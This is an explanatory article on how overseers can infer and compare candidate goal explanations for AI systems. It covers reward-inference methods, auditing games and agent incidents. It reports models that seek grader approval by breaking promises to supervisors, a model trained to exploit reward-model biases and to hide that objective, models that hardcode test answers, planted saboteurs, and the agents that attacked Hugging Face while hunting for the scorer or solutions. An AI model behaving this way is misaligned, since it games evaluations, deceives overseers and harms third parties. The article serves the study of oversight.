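# Showing overseers several candidate explanations of an AI system's goals, ranked by fit and simplicity

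## Why one behavior can have many goal explanations

An overseer, meaning a person or team that decides whether to trust, deploy or correct an AI system, often needs to know what the system is trying to achieve and usually has to infer this from its behavior. But the same behavior fits many goals. The overseer could ask for the single best explanation or for a frontier, which is the set of candidate explanations that no other candidate beats on both accuracy and simplicity. Which of the two serves the overseer better is an open question.

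Suppose a software company puts an AI agent on its customer support desk. For each ticket, the agent fixes the problem, asks the customer for details, or passes the ticket to a human. Customers label a ticket "resolved" when their problem is gone, and only then. After 200 tickets, the company's safety team reads the log. The explanation "the agent wants to solve customers' problems" accounts for nearly everything in it. The explanation "the agent wants tickets to be labeled 'resolved'" accounts for exactly the same tickets, because solving the problem was the only way to get the label.

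Suppose the company then changes its software so that a ticket counts as resolved once the customer has been silent for three days. An agent whose goal is to solve problems would carry on as before, but one whose goal is to get tickets marked as resolved would have an easier way to do it. It could ask the customer with the hardest problem for a file that nobody can find, then wait. The safety team would like to know which agent it has before the company makes the change.

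A trained model's behavior can also fit more than one goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts a well-known case in which designers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. The paper itself studies a model that pursues the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, instead of the objective its designers intended. As long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, the two goals produce the same actions.

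In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish between such explanations by changing what a model believed. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training, and trained copies further on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty; others learned the reverse. In a test where the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor, a version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time under the first belief and 9% under the second. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. These results are strong evidence that the late version's honesty in this test depended on what it believed the grader would reward. However, the model might value approval for its own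 sake or seek it to protect some other aim, and the measurement does not distinguish between these goals.

### Who the overseers are

Most overseers work for the companies that build the models, but in late 2026 outsiders began to join them on site. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of the AI safety group's staff will work within OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms. This is largely a question about goals. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines a scheming AI as one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend.

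Such teams see more than the public does, though less than employees do. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who called the assessors' access very narrow and said that none of them can read the company's internal messages. Evidence can remain ambiguous even with better access. The evaluator METR, which had high-level access at Anthropic, reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. METR was studying the speed of AI research, not goals, but an overseer of goals should expect similar ambiguity.

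### The working vocabulary

A *goal explanation* is a statement, in words, code or mathematics, of what a system is trying to achieve, offered to explain its behavior. An example is "The agent wants the label." A *reward function* expresses such a statement as a rule that gives a number to each situation or action, with higher numbers for what the agent supposedly wants. For the label-seeking agent, it might give 1 whenever a ticket's label changes to "resolved" and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation, such as "if the ticket mentions a refund, pass it to a human."

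Goals make attractive explanations because they are often much shorter than policies. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, borrow an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict any of the turns, but can predict that the car will reach the airport. Michaud and colleagues expect that as agents become more capable, their policies will grow more complex while their objectives stay about as complex as before.

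The *planner* is the part of an explanation that describes how an agent turns its goal into actions, including its errors. If the support agent sometimes bungles long tickets, an overseer can conclude that it wants to solve problems but reads long messages badly, or can look for a different goal that would make the bungling deliberate. Assumptions about the planner therefore change which goals look plausible.

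*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from observed behavior. The version that Michaud and colleagues describe searches for a reward function under which the observed behavior is optimal, which assumes a planner that makes no mistakes. Usually the machine studies a human. In their example, a system learns to drive by watching people. The brake indicator on the dashboard lights up whenever a driver brakes, and the system comes to assign reward to braking when the light is on. An overseer who studies an AI agent reverses these roles and can make the same kind of mistake.

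Each candidate explanation needs scores for fit and simplicity. *Fit* is how well an explanation predicts the observed behavior. Researchers often measure it by likelihood, the probability that the explanation gives to what actually happened. A simpler measure for the support agent is the number of its 200 actions that the explanation gets right. *Description length*, the number of bits it takes to write the explanation in a fixed language, measures complexity. Fit alone can't identify the agent's goal, because for any record of behavior, there is a reward function that fits it perfectly. For example, the agent perfectly maximizes a reward function that gives 1 to exactly the actions in the log and 0 to everything else. But that explanation is as long as the log and doesn't predict what the agent will do on ticket 201.

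*Non-identifiability* means that the available data cannot single out one explanation. More data of the same kind would not help, because another 200,000 tickets under the old software would fit both explanations, the label and the solved problem, equally well. Michaud and colleagues showed this in a small grid world where an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching and covering a goal block. They trained a reward function on examples of play, and it learned to give 1 whenever no goal block was visible. The two rules give the same rewards while there is only one block to cover. When the researchers erased the block by hand, the function gave an output close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing.

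Agents trained on the learned reward nevertheless performed almost identically to agents trained on the true reward, even in a second world with two goal blocks. Michaud and colleagues then imagine an object that deletes every goal block when the agent touches it. An agent trained on the learned reward would go straight to that object and earn nothing under the true reward.

### Prediction, representation and intention

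"What is its goal?" can mean three things, and good evidence about one of them may be poor evidence about the others.

Asking what goal a system has can mean asking which goal predicts its behavior. A goal in this sense is a tool for prediction, and using it doesn't require a view of what happens inside the network. Højmark and colleagues mention a coding model that always adds a marker telling the test software to skip difficult tests. The explanation "It wants a high score" predicts that habit well, but the model may have learned only the habit, without ever reasoning about how it is scored.

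It can also mean asking which goal the system represents internally and acts on. Højmark and colleagues define a policy as reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader, the reward or the oversight process and acts on its beliefs about them. The coding model with the fixed habit would not qualify. The difference matters when the setting changes, because a model that tracks its grader can find new ways to score well, while a model with a fixed habit keeps doing the same thing.

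Asking what an AI system's goal is can also mean asking which goal its designers intended, and the designers can answer that. But a system's behavior may not match the intended goal. In one test that Højmark and colleagues report, a user asked for a random odd number, while a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewards even numbers. The model returned 4. It was clearly supposed to give an odd number, but that goal predicts its answer badly.

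Overseers who conclude that a system has the intended goal because it passed its tests are confusing whether a goal predicts the system's behavior with whether the system actually has that goal. A model that seeks its grader's approval may also score very well on alignment tests, so a good score does not distinguish it from a model with the intended goal. A frontier built from fit and description length compares explanations only as predictions of behavior, so a point on it is not enough evidence to conclude what is happening inside the network.

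### What to put in front of the overseer

The invented scores below illustrate the choice for the support agent. The last column is each explanation's length plus the bits needed to correct its wrong predictions. Each correction takes about 8.6 bits, with 7.6 to identify the ticket among 200 and 1 to specify which of the two other actions the agent took.

| The agent wants to … | Actions predicted, of 200 | Length in bits | Length plus corrections |
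|---|---|---|---|
| close tickets as fast as possible | 150 | 30 | 462 |
| get the label "resolved" | 190 | 38 | 124 |
| solve customers' problems | 190 | 40 | 126 |
| get the label and keep refunds low | 193 | 70 | 131 |
| do exactly what the log records | 200 | 317 | 317 |

One option is to report only the best explanation. Someone decides how to weigh fit against length, for example by adding them as in the last column, and the overseer sees only the explanation that scores best, which here is that the agent wants the label. This is quick to read and gives the team a definite answer to act on. But the overseer never learns that a second explanation lost by only two bits, a margin that could vanish or reverse if the team wrote the explanations in a slightly different language.

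One option is to report the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Here the frontier has four members: speed, the label, the label with low refunds, and the log itself. Computing it doesn't require deciding how much fit to trade for simplicity, and it shows the overseer the goal about refunds, which the company would surely want to check. But it excludes "solve customers' problems", the goal the designers intended, because the label fits equally well and is two bits shorter. Both would have stayed if they were the same length, so the proposal also needs a rule for near-ties. Under the full proposal, a team produces candidates, scores them, computes the frontier, restores the near-ties, lets a human choose, and tests the choice.

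The overseer should see every candidate whose total is close to the best. With a tolerance of five bits, that includes both the goal about the label and the goal about the solved problem, which is the most important comparison in this case. Statisticians use the term "Rashomon set" for all the models in a class that perform within a chosen tolerance of the best. The goal about refunds is six bits behind, so it is left out. A tolerance of seven would have kept it, and the team can't determine from the log which tolerance to use.

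The team can instead report a posterior, which is the probability of each candidate after taking the data into account. If every extra bit in the last column halves a candidate's weight, the label gets 79%, solving problems 20% and the goal about refunds 1%, with almost nothing left for the other two. This is the most informative option if the probabilities are reliable. They depend on how plausible each goal seemed before anyone opened the log, which in this calculation depends entirely on the length of the goal's description.

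None of the four reports includes a goal that nobody put on the list, and none can show whether the agent's goal is the label or the solved problem. The log doesn't contain enough information to tell, so only the agent's behavior in a new situation, such as under the three-day rule, could settle the question. A report can at most make the overseer aware of this uncertainty.

A similar frontier appears earlier in Morgan Rogers's *Goal-directedness via explanations*, a sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong that tries to make goal-directedness precise. In an early post, Rogers sketches a plot of goal explanations by complexity and accuracy. The edge of the plot marks the best accuracy at each level of complexity, and Rogers uses that edge to judge the whole class of explanations. If a system really pursues a goal, a little added complexity should greatly increase accuracy. If it does not,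 only complex explanations will be accurate. Rogers would then compare the curve with one for another type of explanation, such as algorithms. The sketch has axes but no data, because Rogers did not yet know what shape to expect.

Rogers was interested in the shape of the curve as a measure of how goal-directed a system is, whereas an overseer has to choose among the individual points on it. One difficulty Rogers raises also applies to the overseer's choice. When a wasp flies into a trap of sugar water and dies there, "it wants to be in the trap" scores better than "it wants sugar", although the wasp was surely after the sugar. Rogers's remedy is to let explanations include the agent's limited knowledge and reasoning, which the planner represents.

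No published experiment appears to have tested the whole procedure on goal explanations, from producing the candidates to testing the one a human chose. The evidence for and against it comes from work on its individual steps.

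## Inferring a set of reward functions from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning usually returns one reward function, but a method can instead return the *feasible set*, the set of all reward functions under which the observed policy is optimal. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, note that even someone who knew the policy exactly could not narrow this set to one member, and that its members can lead to different behavior once the environment changes.

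### Rewards that leave behavior unchanged

Suppose the support agent's queue is either backed up or clear. Each hour, the agent can keep the queue as it is or switch it to the other state. It always clears a backlog and never lets a new one form. Each hour of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. Each row of this invented example shows a different reward function, and the last column shows the total reward the agent would lose by making one wrong choice.

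| The agent wants … | Keep backlog | Clear backlog | Keep queue clear | Let backlog form | Loss from one wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a clear queue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| no backlog | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| a clear queue, five times as much | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| to clear backlogs and not let them form | 0 | 9 | 0 | −9 | 0.9 |
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All five belong to the feasible set. Subtracting 1 from every entry turns the "a clear queue" reward function into the "no backlog" one. Adding a constant to every reward changes the total for every course of action by the same amount, so the best course of action doesn't change. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives an everyday example, in which someone who walks from A to B may like B or dislike A. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number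 also keeps courses of action in the same order. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) notes that when a reward is a weighted sum of features, only the direction of the weights matters.

The goal of clearing backlogs comes from *reward shaping*, which gives each state a number Φ, its potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount of 0.9. Over a long run, each later state's potential is added once and subtracted once, and after discounting these cancel. Only the potential of the starting state remains, which the agent cannot affect. With Φ = 10 for a clear queue and Φ = 0 for a backlog, shaping turns the goal "a clear queue" into a reward of 0 for having a clear queue and 9 for clearing a backlog.

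An agent that wants nothing is also in the set, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are equal.

For agents that choose somewhat at random, Shehab and colleagues use an exact formula for the rewards that produce a given policy π:

r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) + ν_t(s) − γ E[ν_{t+1}(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state and E is an average over the possible next states. The function ν can be anything, so shaping again leaves one free number for every state at every time step. If the overseer already knows how noisy the agent's planner is, the reward can no longer be rescaled freely, because the frequency of the agent's mistakes reveals the scale of its reward.

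These rewards stop being equivalent when the company changes the setup. Suppose it adds an off switch that ends all reward. With a clear queue, the agent that wants a clear queue expects a total of 10 from carrying on and 1 from pressing the switch. The agent that wants no backlog gets 0 either way, so it has no reason to resist being switched off. Or suppose the command for clearing a backlog breaks. If the reward is for the action, as in the table, the agent that wants to clear backlogs would collect 9 every hour by issuing a command that does nothing.

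Economists also study this difficulty, which they call the identification problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily, at a rate that has changed little. Past data therefore could not show directly what a lower tax would do, so economists inferred what car owners want and computed how they would respond. An overseer who wonders about the three-day rule for closing tickets needs the same kind of prediction.

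Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combined several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit on how far its behavior falls short of the best possible, and kept only the rewards compatible with every limit. Each new demonstrator can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged, and is guaranteed to shrink it if it spends enough time on new state-action pairs and has a low enough limit. Rescaling all rewards to a common total removes differences of scale, but the reward that treats everything alike remains in the set. An overseer might try this with several versions of a model. But the method assumes that one true reward satisfies every declared limit, and the overseer may be trying to find out whether the versions share a goal.

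### A probability for each reward

*Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning* gives each reward function a probability, whereas the feasible set does not distinguish between its members. The method starts with a prior, which is how plausible each reward function seemed before the data. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the observed behavior under that reward function, then rescales the results to get the posterior. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to language models and proposes it as a way to audit their goals.

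The researchers needed a model whose training goal they knew, so they trained copies of small language models to write less toxic text, with an existing toxicity classifier supplying the reward. The original and the trained copy then each continued the same prompts, usually for about 20 tokens. The task was to infer from these pairs of outputs what the training had rewarded.

Each candidate reward is a weighted sum, R(o) = θ·φ(o), where the features φ(o) are numbers that summarize output o, averaged from the language model's internal representation of the text. The researchers froze these features and inferred only the weights θ. Their prior was a normal distribution centered at zero with the same variance for every weight, so no feature started out more important than another.

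The likelihood comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choices. It sets the probability that the trained copy's output o⁺ beats the original's output o⁻ at σ(α(R(o⁺) − R(o⁻))), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and α is a fixed constant. If both outputs have the same reward, the probability is 50%. If α = 1 and the reward of o⁺ is 2 higher, the probability is 88%.

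The posterior has no simple formula, so Bou and colleagues approximated it with a separate normal distribution for each weight (a mean-field approximation) and adjusted the means and variances over 3,000 optimization steps. They split the pairs into five equal rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. To measure the remaining ambiguity, they tracked the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, which under this approximation is the sum of the logarithms of the variances. A lower value means a narrower posterior.

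The models ranged from Pythia with 70 million parameters to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. The inferred reward ranked the trained copy's output higher in 75.2% of test pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 50% for guessing. A perfect score was probably impossible because the original models wrote toxic text for only about 12% to 26% of a set of high-risk prompts, so many pairs may contain no toxic output. On a second task, where the training reward was helpfulness, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%.

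One experiment supports keeping the whole posterior. Bou and colleagues planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts and tried to identify the affected outputs. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The toxicity classifier scored about 0.55 to 0.58, the average inferred reward 0.63 to 0.70, and the spread of the posterior 0.86 to 0.88. The disagreement among plausible rewards therefore contained information that the average lost. However, with a linear reward, this spread grows almost automatically as a text moves away from the training data, which partly explains the 0.989 correlation they report between spread and distance. A simple distance measure might have found the same outputs, but they did not include one in the comparison.

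### Does updating in rounds reduce ambiguity?

Bou and colleagues compared one round of inference with five on Llama-3.2-1B. The log-determinant was −196 after one round and −897 after five, while accuracy on pairs was almost the same, at 76.0% and 75.2%. They conclude that updating in rounds makes the reward more identifiable.

Exact Bayesian updating cannot have this effect. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the product of the likelihoods of all the pairs, and a product does not depend on the order or grouping of its factors. One round and five rounds on the same data would therefore give the same posterior.

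The gap must come from something else. The appendix reporting the comparison does not give the number of pairs used in the single round. If the single round used one fifth of the total, as the first of the five rounds did, the gap may exist because the sequential run had five times as much data. If it used all of them, the gap comes from the approximation or from the optimization, which ran for 3,000 steps in the single round and 15,000 across the five.

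A rough calculation suggests that the amount of data explains the difference between the log-determinants of −196 and −897. Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 numbers. If the prior variance was 1, a log-determinant of −196 means that a typical weight kept about 91% of its variance. Five times as much evidence would reduce that to about 67% and the log-determinant to about −830, which is close to the reported −897. The final result also looks less dramatic in these terms, because a typical weight still has about 65% of its original variance at −897.

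The approximation can also hide the kind of ambiguity that matters most to an overseer. Suppose two features always take the same value in the data, as the label and the solved problem do in the support agent's log. The data can then determine only the sum of their weights. Suppose also that each weight has a prior variance of 1, and that there are enough data to reduce the variance of either weight to 0.01 if the other were known. Under the exact posterior, the difference between the weights still has a variance of 2, the same as before any data. The mean-field approximation treats the weights as independent and gives a variance of 0.02. An overseer would see near-certainty about the difference even though the data contain no information about it, so a falling log-determinant is not enough evidence that the ambiguity has gone.

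Bou and colleagues then used the inferred rewards to train the original model. The reward from round 1 led to reward hacking, where a model scores well on a reward while defeating its purpose. The model answered toxic prompts with harmless but useless fragments such as "Edit. And". The rewards from rounds 2 to 5 produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the original classifier had.

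They blame the failure on the ambiguity left after round 1, but the width of the posterior alone cannot explain the hacking, because this stage uses only the posterior mean, which is a single reward function. A wide posterior and a narrow one with the same mean would produce the same trained model. By round 2 the mean was based on twice as many pairs, so it was probably just a better estimate. If the single round in the other comparison was also round 1, then a reward function that led to hacking predicted the pairs as well as one that did not. Either way, the audit trains on a single reward estimate, even though it was motivated by objections to using one.

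### Choosing one reward after all

Lazzati and Metelli also end with one reward, but they justify their choice. Some existing methods use an arbitrary member of the feasible set, which may not be the right one. Another optimizes for the worst case in the set, which can make the agent very cautious. Lazzati and Metelli prefer the policy with the smallest average loss across the set.

Planning for the average reward, which Lazzati and Metelli call the *centroid*, gives the policy that does best on average over all the rewards. This works because any fixed policy's expected total reward is a linear function of the reward table, so the policy's average score over all the rewards equals its score under the average reward.

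The feasible set is unbounded and has no average, so averaging requires first restricting the set to a bounded region. A common choice treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli show that this seemingly neutral prior favors some policies before anyone has seen any behavior, because more of the rewards in that range make those policies optimal. They reshape the region to give every policy an equal share of it. An overseer who reads a posterior over goals should expect a similar bias in any prior that looks neutral.

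The centroid averages the candidate rewards, which discards the disagreement between them. Suppose the label and the solved problem are equally likely goals for the support agent, each worth 1 point. The average reward gives half a point for the label and half for the solution. Under the three-day rule, an agent with this reward would solve problems that take less than half a point of effort and wait out the other customers. An agent whose only goal is the label would wait out everyone, and one whose goal is to solve problems would keep working on most of the hard cases, so the average predicts neither agent's behavior. It may still be a sensible reward for someone who has to deploy a policy without knowing more, which is the problem Lazzati and Metelli set out to solve.

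Shehab and colleagues study rewards that can change over time. They look for the simplest reward that explains the policy, meaning the one with the fewest changes or the fewest underlying features. To minimize changes, their algorithm works backward from the last step. It covers as long a period as possible with a single unchanging reward that fits the policy, then starts another. They prove that this gives the fewest possible changes.

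This rule discards any goal that really did change more often, and the algorithm breaks ties without reporting them. Within each period, it picks any reward function that fits the behavior. When a change could have happened on several dates, it always returns the earliest. An overseer who asked when an agent's goal changed could therefore get a date that depends more on how the algorithm breaks ties than on the agent.

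Every reward function in a feasible set fits the policy perfectly, so a frontier of fit and simplicity drawn over that set would contain only the simplest one, along with any exact ties. The frontier can offer overseers a choice between fit and simplicity only if the list also includes explanations that fit imperfectly.

### Rewards written as programs

An overseer cannot read most inferred rewards. In *The Alignment Auditor*, a reward for Llama-3.2-1B is a list of weights on unnamed features. Rawat and Rust describe a 360-million-parameter Google Maps model of route preferences. A short program is easier to inspect, and anyone can measure its length.

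*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write reward functions in Python from examples of behavior. The model receives successful demonstrations and examples of random behavior, and writes a first set of programs meant to score the demonstrations higher. In each of up to 100 generations, the model revises programs using examples they scored wrongly, and the search keeps the 20 programs that best separate the two kinds of behavior. The search then returns the best program.

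In BabyAI, a set of simple maze tasks, eight demonstrations per task were enough to produce programs that perfectly separated successes from other states in all 20 tasks. Perfect separation did not guarantee the right goal. In a task where the agent must open two doors in order, the method often proposed a reward that ignored the order. In another, where the agent must sort colored balls into two rooms, the reward sometimes depended on picking up and dropping the balls but not on where they landed. Sapora and colleagues say that a relevant counterexample easily fixes such errors. Someone has to notice the error first, and a readable program makes that more likely.

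A reader can see from their reward program for setting a timer on an Android phone that it gives 100 points when the right digits are on the screen, whether or not the timer has started. The program also gives small amounts for opening the right tab and for getting the first digits right. These partial rewards help an agent learn, but they make the program longer and reveal little about the final goal, so the length of the code is an imperfect measure of how complex the goal is.

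Reading a program's comments is not enough, because they can misdescribe the code. In the program for Hopper, a simulated robot, a comment describes a bonus for negative values of a certain reading, but the code adds twice the reading, so negative values lower the reward. This line and a later one together penalize any departure from zero. The penalty is also closer to a description of what successful states look like than to a statement of what the robot is trying to do.

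GRACE returns one program and discards the rest, and its score doesn't penalize length. An overseer could measure the length of all 20 programs that survive the search and plot a frontier of fit against length, but because the search selects only for fit, it may already have discarded the short ones.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) comes closer to what an overseer would need. A robot gets one to three demonstrations of a task, such as putting utensils upright in a pot in order of size. A vision-language model proposes Python programs that describe the demonstrator's intent as goals, ordered steps and constraints. For each program, a planner then estimates how rational the demonstration would have been if that program were correct.

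This score depends on what the demonstrator could have done instead. A detour is evidence for an intermediate goal only if a more direct route was available. Someone might keep a mug upright while moving it to a coaster. If most other easy ways of moving it would have tipped it, the explanation that includes "keep it upright" gains support. The system can add a bonus for short programs to this score. It turns the totals into weights, gives them to the vision-language model and prompts it for better candidates. At the end, the system can return the best program, the top few or the whole weighted pool.

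The method raised success by 34 percentage points with one demonstration and 28 with three, compared with planning by a vision-language model without this scoring. Those figures measure how well the robot carried out the task in new scenes, and nobody used the pool to decide whether to trust a system. The demonstrators were people operating the equipment, not AI agents with goals of their own. But the pool holds readable goals, and the system scores fit and length separately before adding the two scores. Reporting both scores would be enough to draw a frontier of fit against length.

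Some behavior may be explainable without a goal. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang et al., 2025) represents behavior directly as short programs, such as "wait for the green light, then go". A language model proposes the scripts. Each script gives most of the probability to the action it predicts and divides the rest among the others, and the method weights the scripts by how well they match what the agent did. Its predictions were up to 50% more accurate than those of competing methods. An overseer's list should probably include a few such scripts, since the coding model that always skips difficult tests may be following a habit rather than pursuing a goal. But a script that describes how the support agent handles tickets today gives little indication of what the agent would do under the three-day rule.

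Programs are also limited to the variables their authors make available. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that a reward can be precise and still misaligned with the intended behavior when those variables miss an important part of the task. If the support log records labels but not whether the customer's problem went away, no program written over that log can express the goal the designers intended, however many candidates the method returns.

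## Candidate explanations from audits and from inside the network

People who audit language models usually write their explanations as sentences, such as "the model flatters every user" or "the model is trying to please its grader". An overseer can read a sentence, unlike a list of inferred reward weights, and a sentence can refer to things that no log records. But the number of possible sentences is unlimited, so much of an auditor's work is thinking of the right one. Researchers measure how well auditors do this with *auditing games*, in which one team trains a model to have a particular problem and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it.

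### A planted objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic asked four teams to investigate a model with a hidden objective. The model exploited flaws in reward models, the automated scorers that stand in for human judges during training. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

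The researchers first trained Llama on invented documents describing about 50 biases of reward models, such as higher scores for answers that recommend films or contain numbers with needless decimal places. Next, they trained it to favor the answer in each pair that exploited more biases. Finally, they trained it to hide its objective when questioned.

An auditor who chats with this model sees odd habits. It recommends films, urges people to vote and puts the populations of countries in parentheses. These habits could come from a single goal, doing whatever reward models score highly, or from a long list of separate quirks. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers left five of the biases out of the training on pairs. The model exploited those five as well, which a list of trained habits would not predict. A version that only learned to imitate high-scoring answers did not generalize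 this way, so the list may explain that version better. The single-goal explanation is somewhat uncertain even for the first model, because the documents covered all the biases and the model might just be acting like the AI systems it had read about.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams in the original game found the objective. This is encouraging because the teams had to infer the aim behind a set of habits. But this count doesn't show how many rival explanations each team considered, or how close the next-best ones came.

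### Automated auditors

In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played the same game. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. These figures may overstate how well the agent would do on other models, because the researchers also used this game to develop it.

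Pooling helps because one agent may think of a candidate that another misses. If runs succeeded independently, at least one of four would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of ten would succeed 75% of the time. A pool of many agents should therefore have done better than 42%, unless the agents tended to miss the same candidates or the pooling step discarded correct findings. An overseer would want to know which happened, since more agents would help little if they all missed the same candidates, and a longer final list would help only if pooling had discarded correct findings.

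AuditBench is a larger test, with 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behavior using either examples of it or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The auditor is an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. According to a blog post about the benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues, the agent keeps a running list of candidate behaviors and cuts it to at most ten at the end. Another language model compares the list with the planted behavior, and the agent succeeds if any candidate matches.

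With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It did best when a second model wrote a varied batch of prompts, ran them all on the target and returned the results. The most successful tool of this kind had the target continue raw text outside the chat format, which raised success to 58.0%. Without the second model, the same tool made almost no difference, and the agent never used it in two thirds of those runs.

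Tools that read or alter the network's internal activations helped less. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

The agent often had good evidence but failed to think of the right explanation. One model hardcoded answers to test cases and presented them as complete solutions. An interpretability tool pointed to features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding puzzles. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The agent had summaries that described exactly this behavior but mistook it for sycophancy.

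Outside suggestions could also narrow the agent's search. In some runs, the agent could read summaries from Petri, an automated tool that tests models in many scenarios. When it read them, it questioned the target about a third as often as in runs without Petri. In half of those runs, it used its questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that it almost never raised on its own. Its overall success rate with Petri was 30.9%, slightly below the rate for chat alone. People may react differently to a list of candidates, but an overseer who gets one should probably look at the behavior before reading it.

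AuditBench doesn't penalize wrong candidates, so a success rate of 58% means that the agent's list included the right behavior in 58% of runs. An overseer who picked one of the ten candidates at random would be right about 6% of the time. The benchmark doesn't score the agent's first choice separately, so it can't show how much an overseer would lose by seeing only that one. Asking the agent to rank its ten candidates would be an easy way to measure this.

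Most of the planted behaviors are also habits with no stated purpose. An agent that writes "always flatters the user" has matched the target, although the model might flatter people to get high ratings, to keep them talking or for no reason. One of the few exceptions is a model that has a hidden goal of getting users attached to it.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) asked an auditor how likely each of five models was to be a saboteur. They had trained three of the models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it, and the other two were harmless. The auditor, a researcher, had two hours to review the results of an automated audit with about 2,100 transcripts. The researcher put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two.

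The automated agent alone would have caught only one saboteur. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its summaries of single transcripts, but this evidence was lost in the overall report and the average scores because all five models also misbehaved in other ways. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Any ranked list of explanations depends on a similar summary, so it could also lose a candidate supported by a few striking pieces of evidence.

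The audit tested whether each model was a saboteur, which is easier to determine than why a model would sabotage. One of the three had also been given invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing it violate safety rules. The probabilities don't distinguish a model with that grievance from one that only imitates examples of sabotage.

### Why did OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face?

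Investigators of a real incident have no planted goal to check their explanations against. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI reported that the agents' goal was to steal solutions to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

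Both motives predict an attack on a site that might hold solutions as well as information about the scorer, but they differ on whether an agent that already has the answers would still attack. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke into a target program. About two days before most of them joined the attack, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any of their tasks. If they had only wanted answers, they could have stopped there. They carried on because they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI had not set up such a check.

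A stolen solution could still have helped by showing the intended way to get the flag. But many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, which would mean there was no solution to steal. This is the best evidence for METR's view, because the two motives lead to different behavior in this situation.

METR also had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label the reason or reasons each one gave.

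| Reason for joining | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the top two reasons. When the AI analysts had to name one primary motive per agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR warns that it had no time to check the labels carefully and that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. For example, an agent might want another agent's records to see how the scorer had treated them. This split is therefore weak evidence, and it doesn't show how many agents had both motives.

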